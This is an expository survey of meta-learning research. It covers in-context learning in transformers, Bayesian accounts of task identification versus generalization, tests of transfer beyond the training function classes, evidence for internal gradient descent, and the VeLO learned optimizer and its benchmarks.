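All the tasks that Kirsch and colleagues made from MNIST come from one generator, so they are one task family, and the tasks made from Fashion-MNIST are another. Among the degrees of distance, going from one to the other counts as a new family with shared structure. Both families have ten classes, and in both an image tends to lie closest to other images of its own class. A learner that gives each query the label of the most similar earlier examples would therefore do fairly well on both.

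CIFAR10 has much less in common with MNIST. Two photographs of a frog can differ in nearly every pixel, so pixel similarity is a poor guide to the class, and GPICL's accuracy falls to 19.4%. Kirsch and colleagues also ran a version that first converted each image into a list of features, using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They again meta-trained only on MNIST, and accuracy on CIFAR10 after about 100 examples rose to around 45%. Photographs of similar objects have similar features, so the improvement is consistent with GPICL having learned to compare a query with its examples, although the experiment does not establish this. Such a rule is useful on many kinds of data, but it would fail on check digits, where neighbouring card numbers have quite different answers.

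Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, used a broader collection of 30 image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. They left one domain out of meta-training at a time and tested the transformer on a dataset from that domain, with five classes and five examples of each. The results were comparable to those of a transformer trained on one large dataset. But every image passed through a feature extractor trained on ImageNet, which contains many animals and vehicles, so the extractor had already been trained on images of large animals even when that domain was left out of meta-training.

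### The Bayesian argument

There is a general reason to expect a meta-trained network to recognise a task rather than learn it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, showed that a network with the lowest possible outer loss predicts by Bayes' rule, with the meta-training distribution as its prior (the probabilities it gives to tasks before seeing any data).

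The outer loop draws a task z with probability P(z) and then data from that task. The network sees the data but not z. Given the data so far, the probability of the next item is therefore an average over the tasks:

P(next | past) = Σ_z P(z | past) · P(next | z, past)

Next, suppose that the outer loss is the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the outcome that occurred. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. If heads has a probability of 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.500, while 0.7 gives 0.526 and 0.9 gives 0.545. The best possible network therefore outputs exactly the average above.

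The weights in that average are the probabilities P(z | past), which by Bayes' rule are proportional to P(z) · P(past | z). A perfectly trained learner therefore gives zero weight to any task that had probability zero in meta-training, whatever the data.

For example, suppose a learner is meta-trained on two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and then tested on a fair coin. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the 0.8 coin is 4⁴ = 256 times as likely as the 0.2 coin, since there are four more heads than tails. The learner therefore predicts heads with probability 0.80. A learner trained on coins of every bias would use the rule (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) and predict 0.52.

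Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks reach this optimum. They meta-trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough for them to calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agent, and their internal states held nearly the same information as its own. This is good evidence that training can reach the optimum on small tasks. However, each episode had new parameters from a continuous distribution, so any bias could occur in the coin tasks. The optimum was therefore a rule for learning any coin's bias, and the experiment could not show whether a network trained on only two coins would ignore other possible biases.

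The derivation alone does not show that a meta-trained network can only identify tasks. That conclusion also requires that the network can represent the optimal predictions and that training finds them, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". In addition, the outer loss depends only on data that meta-training actually produces. The two training coins give 52 heads in 100 tosses about once in eight billion sequences, so a network that predicts 0.52 after such a sequence would have practically the same outer loss as one that predicts 0.80. The loss therefore does not determine which prediction the network makes. Similarly, it does not determine which step-size rule is learned when the rules agree on all training curvatures and differ only outside them.

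### Networks that stop short of the optimum

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether training finds the optimal solution when that solution is to identify which training task produced the examples. Each task was a noisy linear function of eight variables. They drew the coefficients for M such functions from a normal distribution, then trained a transformer on sequences of up to 16 examples generated only from this fixed set of functions.

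They could compute the best prediction for two different priors. If only the M training functions are possible, the best estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of the stored ones:

ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢ, with cᵢ proportional to exp(−(squared error of wᵢ on the examples) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the identifying network from the beginning of the section, and it has the lowest possible training loss. If any function from the normal distribution is possible, the best estimate is ridge regression:

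ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs, y contains the answers and I is the identity matrix. This formula needs no stored functions, and with one variable and no σ² term it is the formula for multiples.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer closely matched the identifying estimate and did badly on new functions. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per function moved the transformer towards identification until the number of functions reached a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), above which it moved the transformer towards ridge regression, even though the sequences still came from the same finite set of functions. Above the threshold, its predictions on new functions became practically optimal, while its training loss remained higher than that of the identifying estimate.

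The premise that training reaches the optimum is therefore false in this experiment, and the network is useful on new functions because training falls short. Too little training is probably not the reason, since training smaller transformers four times as long did not move the threshold. The network also seems to do more than store blurred copies of the training functions, because it beat an identifying estimate that blurs each function by the best possible amount. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training implicitly favours the simpler solution. Adding weight decay, which explicitly favours simpler solutions, lowered the threshold but also made performance worse.

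Raising the number of variables from 8 to 16 and then 32 only roughly doubled the threshold each time, although the number of functions needed to cover the space of possible functions grows exponentially. This is encouraging for meta-learning on harder tasks, since the network doesn't have to be trained on something close to every task.

They describe the new functions as fundamentally different from the training functions, which is an overstatement if it means a different kind of task. The new functions came from the same normal distribution as the training functions, so the test is the easiest of the four degrees of distance. When the coefficients came from a Laplace distribution instead, the transformer learned the best estimate for that distribution. The network behaved as if its prior were the distribution that generated the tasks, whereas under the Bayesian argument its prior would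 be the list of training tasks. This is a real form of generalization, but it gives no reason to expect success on nonlinear functions. Whether transformers can beat the Bayesian optimum on functions that their generator could not produce is a separate question.

### Generalization that disappears with more training

Later work explains why the same network can learn at one point in training and only recognise tasks at another. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear regression, on classifying items from labelled examples, and on guessing the mixture of coloured balls in an urn. On all three, the networks behaved like a predictor that identifies which training task it has been given, like one that works for any task the generator can produce, or like a blend of the two. Training on few tasks favoured identification,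 while training on many favoured generalization. With an intermediate number, the network first generalized and then switched to identification later in training.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The identifying predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. Early in training, the bias toward simple solutions dominates. As the training data accumulate, the small advantage in loss counts for more and eventually outweighs the added complexity. Storing more tasks adds more complexity, so the switch comes later. Their model of this trade-off has three free parameters and does not use the network's weights, yet it almost perfectly predicted the network's outputs throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to fit it.

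This makes the usual test on unseen tasks less reliable than it seems. A learner that passes after 100,000 steps may fail after a million, and the failure can't be detected from the outer loss, which falls throughout.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found reasons to think that generalization can also be permanent. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can predict the next symbol either by identifying the chain and recalling its probabilities, or by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Recalling needs a shorter sequence, but counting works for any chain.

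When K was below one threshold, the networks switched to recalling. Above it, they learned to count, but for a range of K they later went back to recalling. The time they spent counting grew with K, roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is a second threshold. This formula becomes infinite at K₂, so Gibson and colleagues propose that networks trained on more than K₂ chains never go back, because they can't reliably store and retrieve so many. This is an extrapolation, since no experiment can run forever, but it agrees with the linear regression result, where longer training above the threshold kept improving performance on new functions.

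Gibson and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that the two strategies use different mechanisms. When a network counts, attention in its second layer picks out the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, a mechanism known as an induction head. When it recalls a chain, it spreads its attention over the whole sequence, builds an internal summary that represents the chain, and uses that summary to adjust the later layers. In these small networks, an experimenter can therefore tell learning from recognising by where the attention goes, without testing the network on new tasks.

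## Transformers that learn function classes in context, tested outside those classes

The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on linear regression succeeded on new functions, but those functions came from the same normal distribution as the training ones. Other experimenters have changed how the functions are generated between training and testing. Linear functions suit this test because least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the examples, works on any of them, however large their weights. A transformer that has learned something as general as least squares should also succeed on linear functions unlike those it was trained on.

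### The experiments of 2022

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on sequences x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, each ending in a query x whose f(x) the network had to predict. In the main experiment, each x was a list of 20 numbers, and f(x) was w·x, the sum of those numbers weighted by the 20 entries of w. The entries of x and w were drawn from a standard normal distribution, with a new w for every sequence. The network used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and was trained on 32 million functions.

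Without noise, 20 examples determine 20 weights, so the error of least squares then drops to 0. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorizing the training functions can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then changed the sequences without retraining the network. The table gives the errors after 40 examples.

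| Change at test time | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs vary in only 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.00057 |
| Each input coordinate keeps one sign in all the examples but not in the query | 0.004 |
| Weights multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |

Though trained on data without noise, the network also tracked least squares when the answers contained noise, except near 20 examples. When some input directions varied much more than others, it matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. Its clearest weakness was in handling changes to the scale of the inputs. All these tests use linear functions, so they belong to the second degree of distance, the same family with a shifted range.

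Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on random two-layer neural networks with 100 ReLU units, and tested it on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. A two-layer network fitted to the same examples with a variant of gradient descent scored 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003. The transformer did transfer to a new family of functions, but a closely related one, because a pair of ReLU units can represent any linear function exactly, with one handling the positive values of w·x and the other the negative values.

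A third transformer, trained on random decision trees, had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used hand-designed method. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on. The transformer's advantage over this general method therefore came at least partly from learning the kind of tree it was trained on, and Garg and colleagues did not report its error on other kinds.

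### Training on part of a sphere

Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions whose weight vectors pointed in every direction. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) restricted the directions. Its tasks were linear functions of ten variables with a weight vector w of length 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap of that sphere, containing every w within an angle φ of a fixed vector v. On a globe with v at the North Pole, φ = 90° gives the northern hemisphere, and φ = 120° extends the cap to 30° south of the equator.

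They trained 12 ten-layer transformers, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, on sequences of 50 examples. They then tested each network on narrow bands of the sphere at increasing angles from v. With caps below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it, although those trained on caps of 45° or more had some success outside. Above about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle, even at angles the training tasks didn't cover. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

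A network that reached the Bayesian optimum could not do this, because it would give zero weight to every task outside the cap. At best, it would answer a task beyond the edge as if it were the nearest task inside. For φ = 120° and a test task at the opposite pole, the nearest training task is 60° away. If two weight vectors of length 1 are an angle α apart, the average squared difference between their answers is 2 − 2cos α, which is 1 at 60°, the same error as always answering 0. The transformer had a low error there because its training had not reached the optimum, which is also why Raventós and colleagues' networks succeeded on new functions.

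The gap in the training data was smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere and a cap of 135° about 99%. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Goddard and colleagues also found the threshold at about 120° with three variables, where a cap of that size contains only 75% of the sphere. Networks with two or three layers had the same threshold.

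On short sequences, the specialised networks beat least squares on tasks inside their cap. Five examples determine w in only five of the ten directions, so least squares has an average error of 0.5. In a cap of 15°, a network that ignored the examples and always answered v·x would have an error of at most 2 − 2cos 15°, or 0.07. After ten examples without noise, least squares is exact, and with many examples the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Comparing the networks on short sequences from the training cap would therefore favour the ones that transfer least.

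Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the cap's angle and the number of distinct training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks, they succeeded only inside the cap if it was narrow, and everywhere if it was wide. A transition to general success also appeared at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° for small nonlinear networks with 12 parameters, depending on how the experimenters drew the parameters. This suggests that the effect is not limited to linear functions, though in every case the test tasks came from the same family as the training tasks.

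### Larger answers and missing directions

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, reached a much more negative conclusion from a simpler family of functions. Their functions had the form f(x) = ax + b, where x is a single number, so two examples without noise determine the function. They trained over 30 transformers of various sizes. When a, b and x came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a 12-layer transformer had almost no error on new functions. When they drew a and b from wider distributions, the squared error rose to 0.3 at a standard deviation of 3, 2.9 at 5 and 73.5 at 10. At 10, always answering 0 would have given an error of 199, but averaging the answers of the three nearest examples would have given only 4.0.

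Naim and colleagues traced the errors to limits that the predictions did not exceed, which they called boundary values. They trained networks on values of a, b and x between −5 and 5, so the largest possible answer was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On f(x) = 9x, the predictions followed the line until the answers reached about 30 and then stayed near 30. Much larger answers in the sequence made the predictions erratic. Training on a wider range moved the boundaries outwards but made the networks less accurate on small values.

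They concluded that the networks did not use linear regression, since a network that had estimated a and b would have continued the line. This is a sound objection to the claim that the networks learned linear functions in general, but it is weaker as a claim about what they do inside the training boundaries. The slope 9 was also outside the training range, yet the predictions followed the line as long as the answers stayed below 30. A network that fitted a line and then clipped its output to between −30 and 30 would have the same training loss as one that didn't clip. The same is true of the step-size rule that estimates the curvature correctly and then clips its estimate. However, clipping the output doesn't explain the erratic predictions, so something inside the network must also have failed when the examples were large.

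Goddard and colleagues' success is compatible with these failures, even though both tests stay in one family and shift its range. On the sphere every w has length 1, so changing its direction leaves the typical size of the answers the same. When Goddard and colleagues varied the length, they reported perfect transfer to shorter weight vectors, which produce smaller answers. Naim and colleagues made the answers larger than those in training. A network can therefore transfer well under one kind of shift and badly under another within the same family, and distance from the training functions alone doesn't predict which will happen.

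The networks that Naim and colleagues trained on normal distributions failed where a Bayes-optimal learner would have succeeded. A normal distribution gives some probability to every a and b, however large, so the optimal learner would continue the line. The networks fell short because functions with very large coefficients almost never appeared in training, so they contributed almost nothing to the outer loss. Falling short of the optimum limited transfer here, although it helped transfer on the sphere.

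A different kind of failure occurs when test inputs vary in directions that were missing from training. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 variables whose inputs varied in only 10 dimensions, then tested it on inputs that varied in all 20. Least squares still worked, but the transformer failed. Restricting the weights instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Garg and colleagues had tested the opposite change, from 20 dimensions in training to 10 in the test, which explains why their network still worked.

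The architecture is probably part of the reason. The transformer first multiplies each input by a matrix of trained weights. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the gradient cannot adjust how the matrix treats that direction. Least squares treats all directions alike by construction. Even a narrow cap on Goddard and colleagues' sphere contains weight vectors that vary in every direction. Goddard and colleagues suggested that orthogonal tasks are harder because their inner product with the training tasks, the natural measure of similarity for linear functions, is zero.

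### Functions of another kind

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested the third degree of distance, a new family with shared structure. They trained one transformer each on linear functions, quadratic functions (each input squared, then weighted and added up) and two-layer ReLU networks, then tested each on the other two classes. With enough examples, each transformer made about the same errors as a model from its own training class fitted to those examples by gradient descent.

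Suppose a learner that handles only functions of the form wx receives examples of y = x², with x drawn from the standard normal distribution. The positive and negative inputs cancel out, so with many examples the best w is 0. The learner then always answers 0, and its average squared error stays at 3, as it does for least squares with the same form of function. When tested on another class, the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions also showed a known peculiarity of linear regression, a sharp rise in error when the number of examples equals the number of variables, here 20.

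Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes and tested it on four new ones, such as cubic functions and networks with sigmoid units. It did about as well as the best of the three single-class transformers, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. They explained this as a choice among the kinds of function seen in training. For a simplified case, in which the training tasks form clusters of similar linear functions, the optimal prediction gives the clusters weights that satisfy

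weight of A / weight of B = (training share of A / training share of B) · exp(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_fit)

Ψ_inputs measures how much closer the test inputs are to the inputs of cluster A than to those of cluster B. Wang and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that Ψ_fit is at least zero when A's function fits the examples at least as well as B's. A cluster therefore tends to get more weight when its function fits the examples well, whether or not the true function belongs to any cluster. In the terms of the previous section, such a network identifies a class of functions and then learns a particular function within it.

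They also tested Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model from 2024. It had to sort words into ten classes by a random linear rule that its training text is unlikely to have contained, and its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from random guessing. It did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the word and repeat its label. A GPT-2 model trained on the sorting task could do it, so the task was learnable. This is one artificial task and one model, so it doesn't indicate how later and much larger models would do.

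Goddard, Naim and Wang, with their respective colleagues, tested different kinds of generalization, so their findings do not conflict. In Goddard's study a network learned linear functions in directions absent from training, in Naim's a network failed when the functions' values grew too large, and in Wang's a network applied the methods of its training class to other classes. Wider training extended success to the whole sphere of linear functions, but in Wang's study more variety within the training class did not help with a different class. Training on ReLU networks, a more flexible class, did help, because they can approximate all four of the new classes. All the functions in these tests were regular enough for some rule learned from smooth functions to be useful, so none came from an unrelated family.

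### Gradient descent inside the network

If a trained transformer behaves like least squares within its training range, it may be running a standard learning algorithm internally. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Take the examples (1, 3.2), (2, 5.8) and (3, 9.1), and fit a multiple w by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. With the loss equal to half the sum of squared errors and a step size η, the first step gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a query q is therefore

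η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input, can compute this expression directly. It multiplies the query by each xᵢ and uses the results to weight the answers yᵢ in a sum. With η = 0.05 and q = 5, the prediction is 10.5 after one step, 13.7 after two and 14.6 after three, approaching the least-squares answer of 15.04. A network could run one step in each layer.

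Two groups argued that trained transformers do something like this. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression on linear functions. They also found that the predictions of trained transformers closely matched those of gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, and reported that they learn to implement one step of gradient descent. To explain these observations, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that one step is the best such a layer can do.

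Two papers extend the list of algorithms that transformers can implement. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) proves that each layer of a transformer can approximate one step of a method for solving the Lasso, a form of regression that favours coefficients of exactly zero. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs transformer weights that compute the exact least-squares formula. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

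*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) comes closer to that question by reporting cases in which a small transformer, trained to output least-squares estimates, mainly used a closed-form calculation built on the step that rescales activations between layers. An unidentified mechanism also improved the fit. The queries came from the training distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the calculation works outside it. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that transformers use yet another algorithm for classification. The algorithm that training produces therefore seems to depend on the task and the architecture.

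The strongest objections concern ordinary transformers, which use softmax attention (it turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1). A post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, argues that von Oswald and colleagues' abstract seems to promise to explain how GPT learns from a few examples, when they understood only regression problems. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* describes a 2024 finding that adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause errors, transfer poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and even between transformers trained from different random starting points. If they all ran the same algorithm, the same attacks should work on all of them.

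### What a shift test can establish

A network's failure on shifted data can refute the claim that it runs a particular algorithm only if that algorithm works on the same data. In the example above, the sum of xᵢ² is 14, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the best w by 1 − 0.05 × 14, or 0.3. If we triple the inputs, the sum becomes 126 and the factor becomes −5.3, so each step makes the error larger. If we instead make the answers ten times as large, the factor stays at 0.3 and gradient descent converges as before. Garg and colleagues' network performed much better with tripled weights than with tripled inputs, as one would expect of gradient descent with a fixed step size. Its failure on tripled inputs is therefore evidence against exact least squares but not against gradient descent.

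Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested the more informative shift in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with five unknown weights and 20 examples, then scaled up the true weights, and with them the answers, while drawing the inputs from the same distribution. If the network kept the same relative accuracy, making the answers ten times as large would multiply its squared error by 100. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million, whereas gradient descent kept the same order of precision. This is good evidence that the network was not running gradient descent in general, although it could have been approximating it within the training range.

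Transformers' limited accuracy within the training range raises a further doubt. Liu and colleagues found that adding layers to a transformer at first reduced its error faster than adding steps to gradient descent, but the gains had almost stopped by 64 layers, at an error about a million times larger than gradient descent reaches. Hill and colleagues found that, even on familiar data, their transformer's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. Gradient descent relies on exact multiplication, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of softmax attention with one head cannot square a number exactly for all inputs.

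They then replaced softmax attention with architectures that can multiply exactly, and trained these to perform individual steps of gradient descent rather than produce whole solutions. With the learned step applied repeatedly, one of these models had an error on shifted answers about 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. Here the outer loop found a widely applicable procedure, but only after the experimenters had chosen the algorithm and supplied its steps as training targets.

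## VeLO: a learned optimizer trained on thousands of TPU-months

Metz and colleagues let meta-training determine the algorithm in VeLO (versatile learned optimizer) and relied on a very wide range of neural-network training tasks. The meta-training took four thousand TPU-months. VeLO remains the main test of whether broad, large-scale meta-training is enough to produce a general optimizer.

### A network that writes other networks

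An optimizer has to run for every weight at every step, so it must use little compute. VeLO divides the work between two networks. The smaller one, which has two hidden layers of four units, runs separately for each weight. Its inputs are statistics of that weight's gradients, such as running averages over several time spans. The larger one is an LSTM with 512 units, and VeLO runs one copy for each weight tensor, a block of weights such as one layer's matrix. Even a very large model has far fewer tensors than weights, so the LSTM adds little compute.

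At each step, the LSTM reads summary statistics of its tensor's gradients, signs of whether the training loss is falling or rising, and the fraction of the run that has passed. The copies also share a common signal, so what happens in one layer can affect the others. Each copy then outputs a step-size number s and a list of coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. The coefficients mix a bank of stored weight sets W₁, W₂ and so on into the weights of the small network for that tensor:

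W = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + …

A network that outputs the weights of another is a hypernetwork. For each weight in the tensor, the small network then outputs a number d, and the weight changes, in simplified form, by

0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · s) · ‖p‖

where ‖p‖ is the norm, or overall size, of the tensor's current weights. VeLO can therefore apply a different update rule to each layer and change it during the run. In tests on three small networks, its step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors. They also rose at the start of a run and fell at the end, as they do in many hand-written schedules, although nobody had built a schedule in.

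Because of this flexibility, VeLO's updates take about 46 times as long per weight as SGD's. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add only about 2% to the time of each training step for a 540-billion-parameter model spread over thousands of chips, since computing the gradient takes far longer than using it. In practice, they measured overheads ranging from almost nothing to a doubling of training time.

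VeLO takes the loss as an input, and in one test Metz and colleagues gave it the loss on held-out data instead of the training loss. Once the network began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps and the network overfitted less, though VeLO's meta-training had never involved held-out data. This redirected VeLO only mildly, since the gradients still came from the training loss.

### Four weeks of meta-training

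The outer loop needs to know how a change in θ affects the outer loss, which for VeLO is the training loss at the end of the run. Tracing that effect back through thousands of steps uses a lot of memory and gives unstable results, because a tiny change in θ can send the whole run along a different path. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead. The method adds a random vector ε to θ and trains the task to the end, then subtracts ε from θ and trains it again. It repeats this for many vectors, whose entries have variance σ², and estimates

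gradient of L ≈ average of ε · (L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)) / 2σ²

Suppose θ is a single number, and the final loss is 0.50 when θ is raised by 0.1 and 0.54 when it is lowered by 0.1. The estimated slope is −0.04/0.2 = −0.2, so the outer loop increases θ. Each comparison requires two complete training runs.

Losses on different tasks have different scales, so Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's gradient to length 1 before averaging. As they point out, the outer loop then no longer minimises any well-defined outer loss. Arguments that assume a network has the lowest possible outer loss, such as the Bayesian one, therefore apply only loosely to VeLO.

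No ready-made collection of training tasks exists, so the VeLO team wrote a generator. It picks a type of model, such as a fully connected network, convolutional network, transformer or autoencoder, and then a dataset, a loss, a size and an activation function. Some of the tasks involve training other learned optimizers. The generator also alters tasks at random, for example by rescaling the weights, delaying the gradients by a few steps or replacing them with noisy estimates. To save compute, it favours tasks that run fast. The fully connected networks have at most four hidden layers of up to 128 units, and their input images are at most 32 pixels wide.

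The run took about four weeks on up to four thousand chips, and Metz and colleagues intervened repeatedly. They moved to larger tasks after 17 days because VeLO was starting to overfit to the small ones. When it diverged on some evaluation tasks, they returned to an earlier copy and doubled the number of tasks per outer step. Finally, they raised the maximum length of training on each task from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO did poorly on long runs. They call the procedure ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they had enough compute for only one run at full scale. With only one run, we can't tell how much of VeLO's performance came from the scale and how much from the choice of tasks or the interventions.

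### The claims on 83 tasks

To evaluate VeLO, Metz and colleagues built a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, each of which trains on one chip in under an hour. They measured an optimizer's speed by counting how many steps Adam, with its step size tuned for each task, needs to match the loss that the optimizer reaches in 10,000 steps. If Adam needs 40,000 steps, the optimizer is four times as fast.

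VeLO beat tuned Adam on all 83 tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than sixteen times as fast on over 14%. A second comparison was with NAdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay and a different form of momentum, run with 1,000 settings on each task. A single run of VeLO beat the best of the 1,000 on more than 85% of the tasks.

These tasks are new but close to the meta-training distribution, so they mostly test the easiest kind of generalization. The benchmark is also not fully independent, because the team assembled it while developing its optimizers and monitored some of its tasks during meta-training.

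The choice of Adam as the baseline also makes VeLO look better. Tuned Adam here uses a constant step size, so noise in the gradients keeps the weights moving around the minimum, and running for four times as long may not help much. VeLO shrinks its steps near the end of a run, which removes much of this noise. In an appendix, Metz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline, the best of tuned Adam, Adam with two kinds of decaying step size, and another variant, RAdam. They also gave results for an extended set of 109 tasks, and the table shows the speeds on that set. An optimizer was slower than its 5th percentile on 5% of the tasks. OptList is a fixed list of settings that earlier work found to do well on many tasks.

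| Optimizer | Runs per task | Against tuned Adam: 5th percentile | Median | Against the stronger yardstick: 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 0.03 | 3.25 | 0.02 | 2.18 |
| OptList, first 10 settings | 10 | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| NAdamW search | 1,000 | 1.47 | 2.70 | 1.07 | 1.75 |

On a typical task, one run of VeLO beats a search of a thousand NAdamW runs. On its worst tasks, though, VeLO is practically useless, while the NAdamW search never does badly. VeLO struggled most with tasks that train other learned optimizers or that use evolution strategies in the inner loop. Meta-training included both kinds of task, so distance from the training distribution doesn't explain these failures.

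### An independent test

Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks. On five of them, VeLO's training loss matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs with different settings. On the sixth, OGBG, it ranked around the middle of the 20 runs. OGBG trains a graph neural network to predict the properties of molecules from graphs of their atoms and bonds.

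*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared the finished VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, each with one default setting. The four test workloads, all from MLCommons, were OGBG, an image classifier on ImageNet, a model that reconstructs medical scans and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. The table gives each optimizer's loss after 150,000 steps on ImageNet and 80,000 on OGBG. Heavy ball and Nesterov are forms of SGD with momentum.

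| Optimizer | ImageNet, training | ImageNet, validation | OGBG, training | OGBG, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0470 | 1.9438 | 0.0165 | 0.0515 |
| NAdam | 0.0571 | 1.9528 | 0.0173 | 0.0509 |
| NAdamW | 0.0470 | 1.6345 | 0.0197 | 0.0483 |
| Heavy ball | 0.2582 | 1.6870 | 0.0341 | 0.0466 |
| Nesterov | 0.2512 | 1.7022 | 0.0331 | 0.0462 |
| VeLO | 0.1046 | 1.5017 | 0.0153 | 0.0522 |

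On ImageNet, VeLO had the best validation loss but more than twice Adam's training loss. On OGBG, it had the best training loss and the worst validation loss. The high ImageNet training loss is the more informative failure, because the outer loop optimized for training loss.

Rezk and colleagues also measured whether each optimizer reached a target score within a time limit. Adam reached the training target on all four workloads, while VeLO reached it only on OGBG. VeLO reached three validation targets, NAdamW two and Adam one. They attribute this reversal to overfitting. If lowering the training loss further makes validation worse, an optimizer that takes fewer steps in the time allowed benefits from stopping early. This explanation seems right for ImageNet, where VeLO trained less thoroughly but did better on validation.

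Metz and colleagues advertise VeLO as needing no tuning, but the user must tell it in advance how many steps the run will have. Rezk and colleagues tried declaring the number of steps that fit into the time limit and 75% of that number. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target on OGBG but missed it on the advertising workload, and with 75% the results were reversed. The best declared length therefore differs between tasks. Hand-designed optimizers with a decaying step size also need to know the run length in advance. For the schedule in the Adam baseline they used, Rezk and colleagues set it to 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps.

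### What counts as a fair baseline?

A hand-designed optimizer's performance depends on its settings, so any comparison depends on how many settings the experimenter tries. On a translation workload, VeLO beat Adam when Metz and colleagues compared it with 20 Adam runs, but lost when they searched 100 settings from a wider range. They had planned for this problem on their own benchmark, where the 1,000-run search is a very strong baseline. On the MLCommons workloads, their baseline was weaker because it included only Adam.

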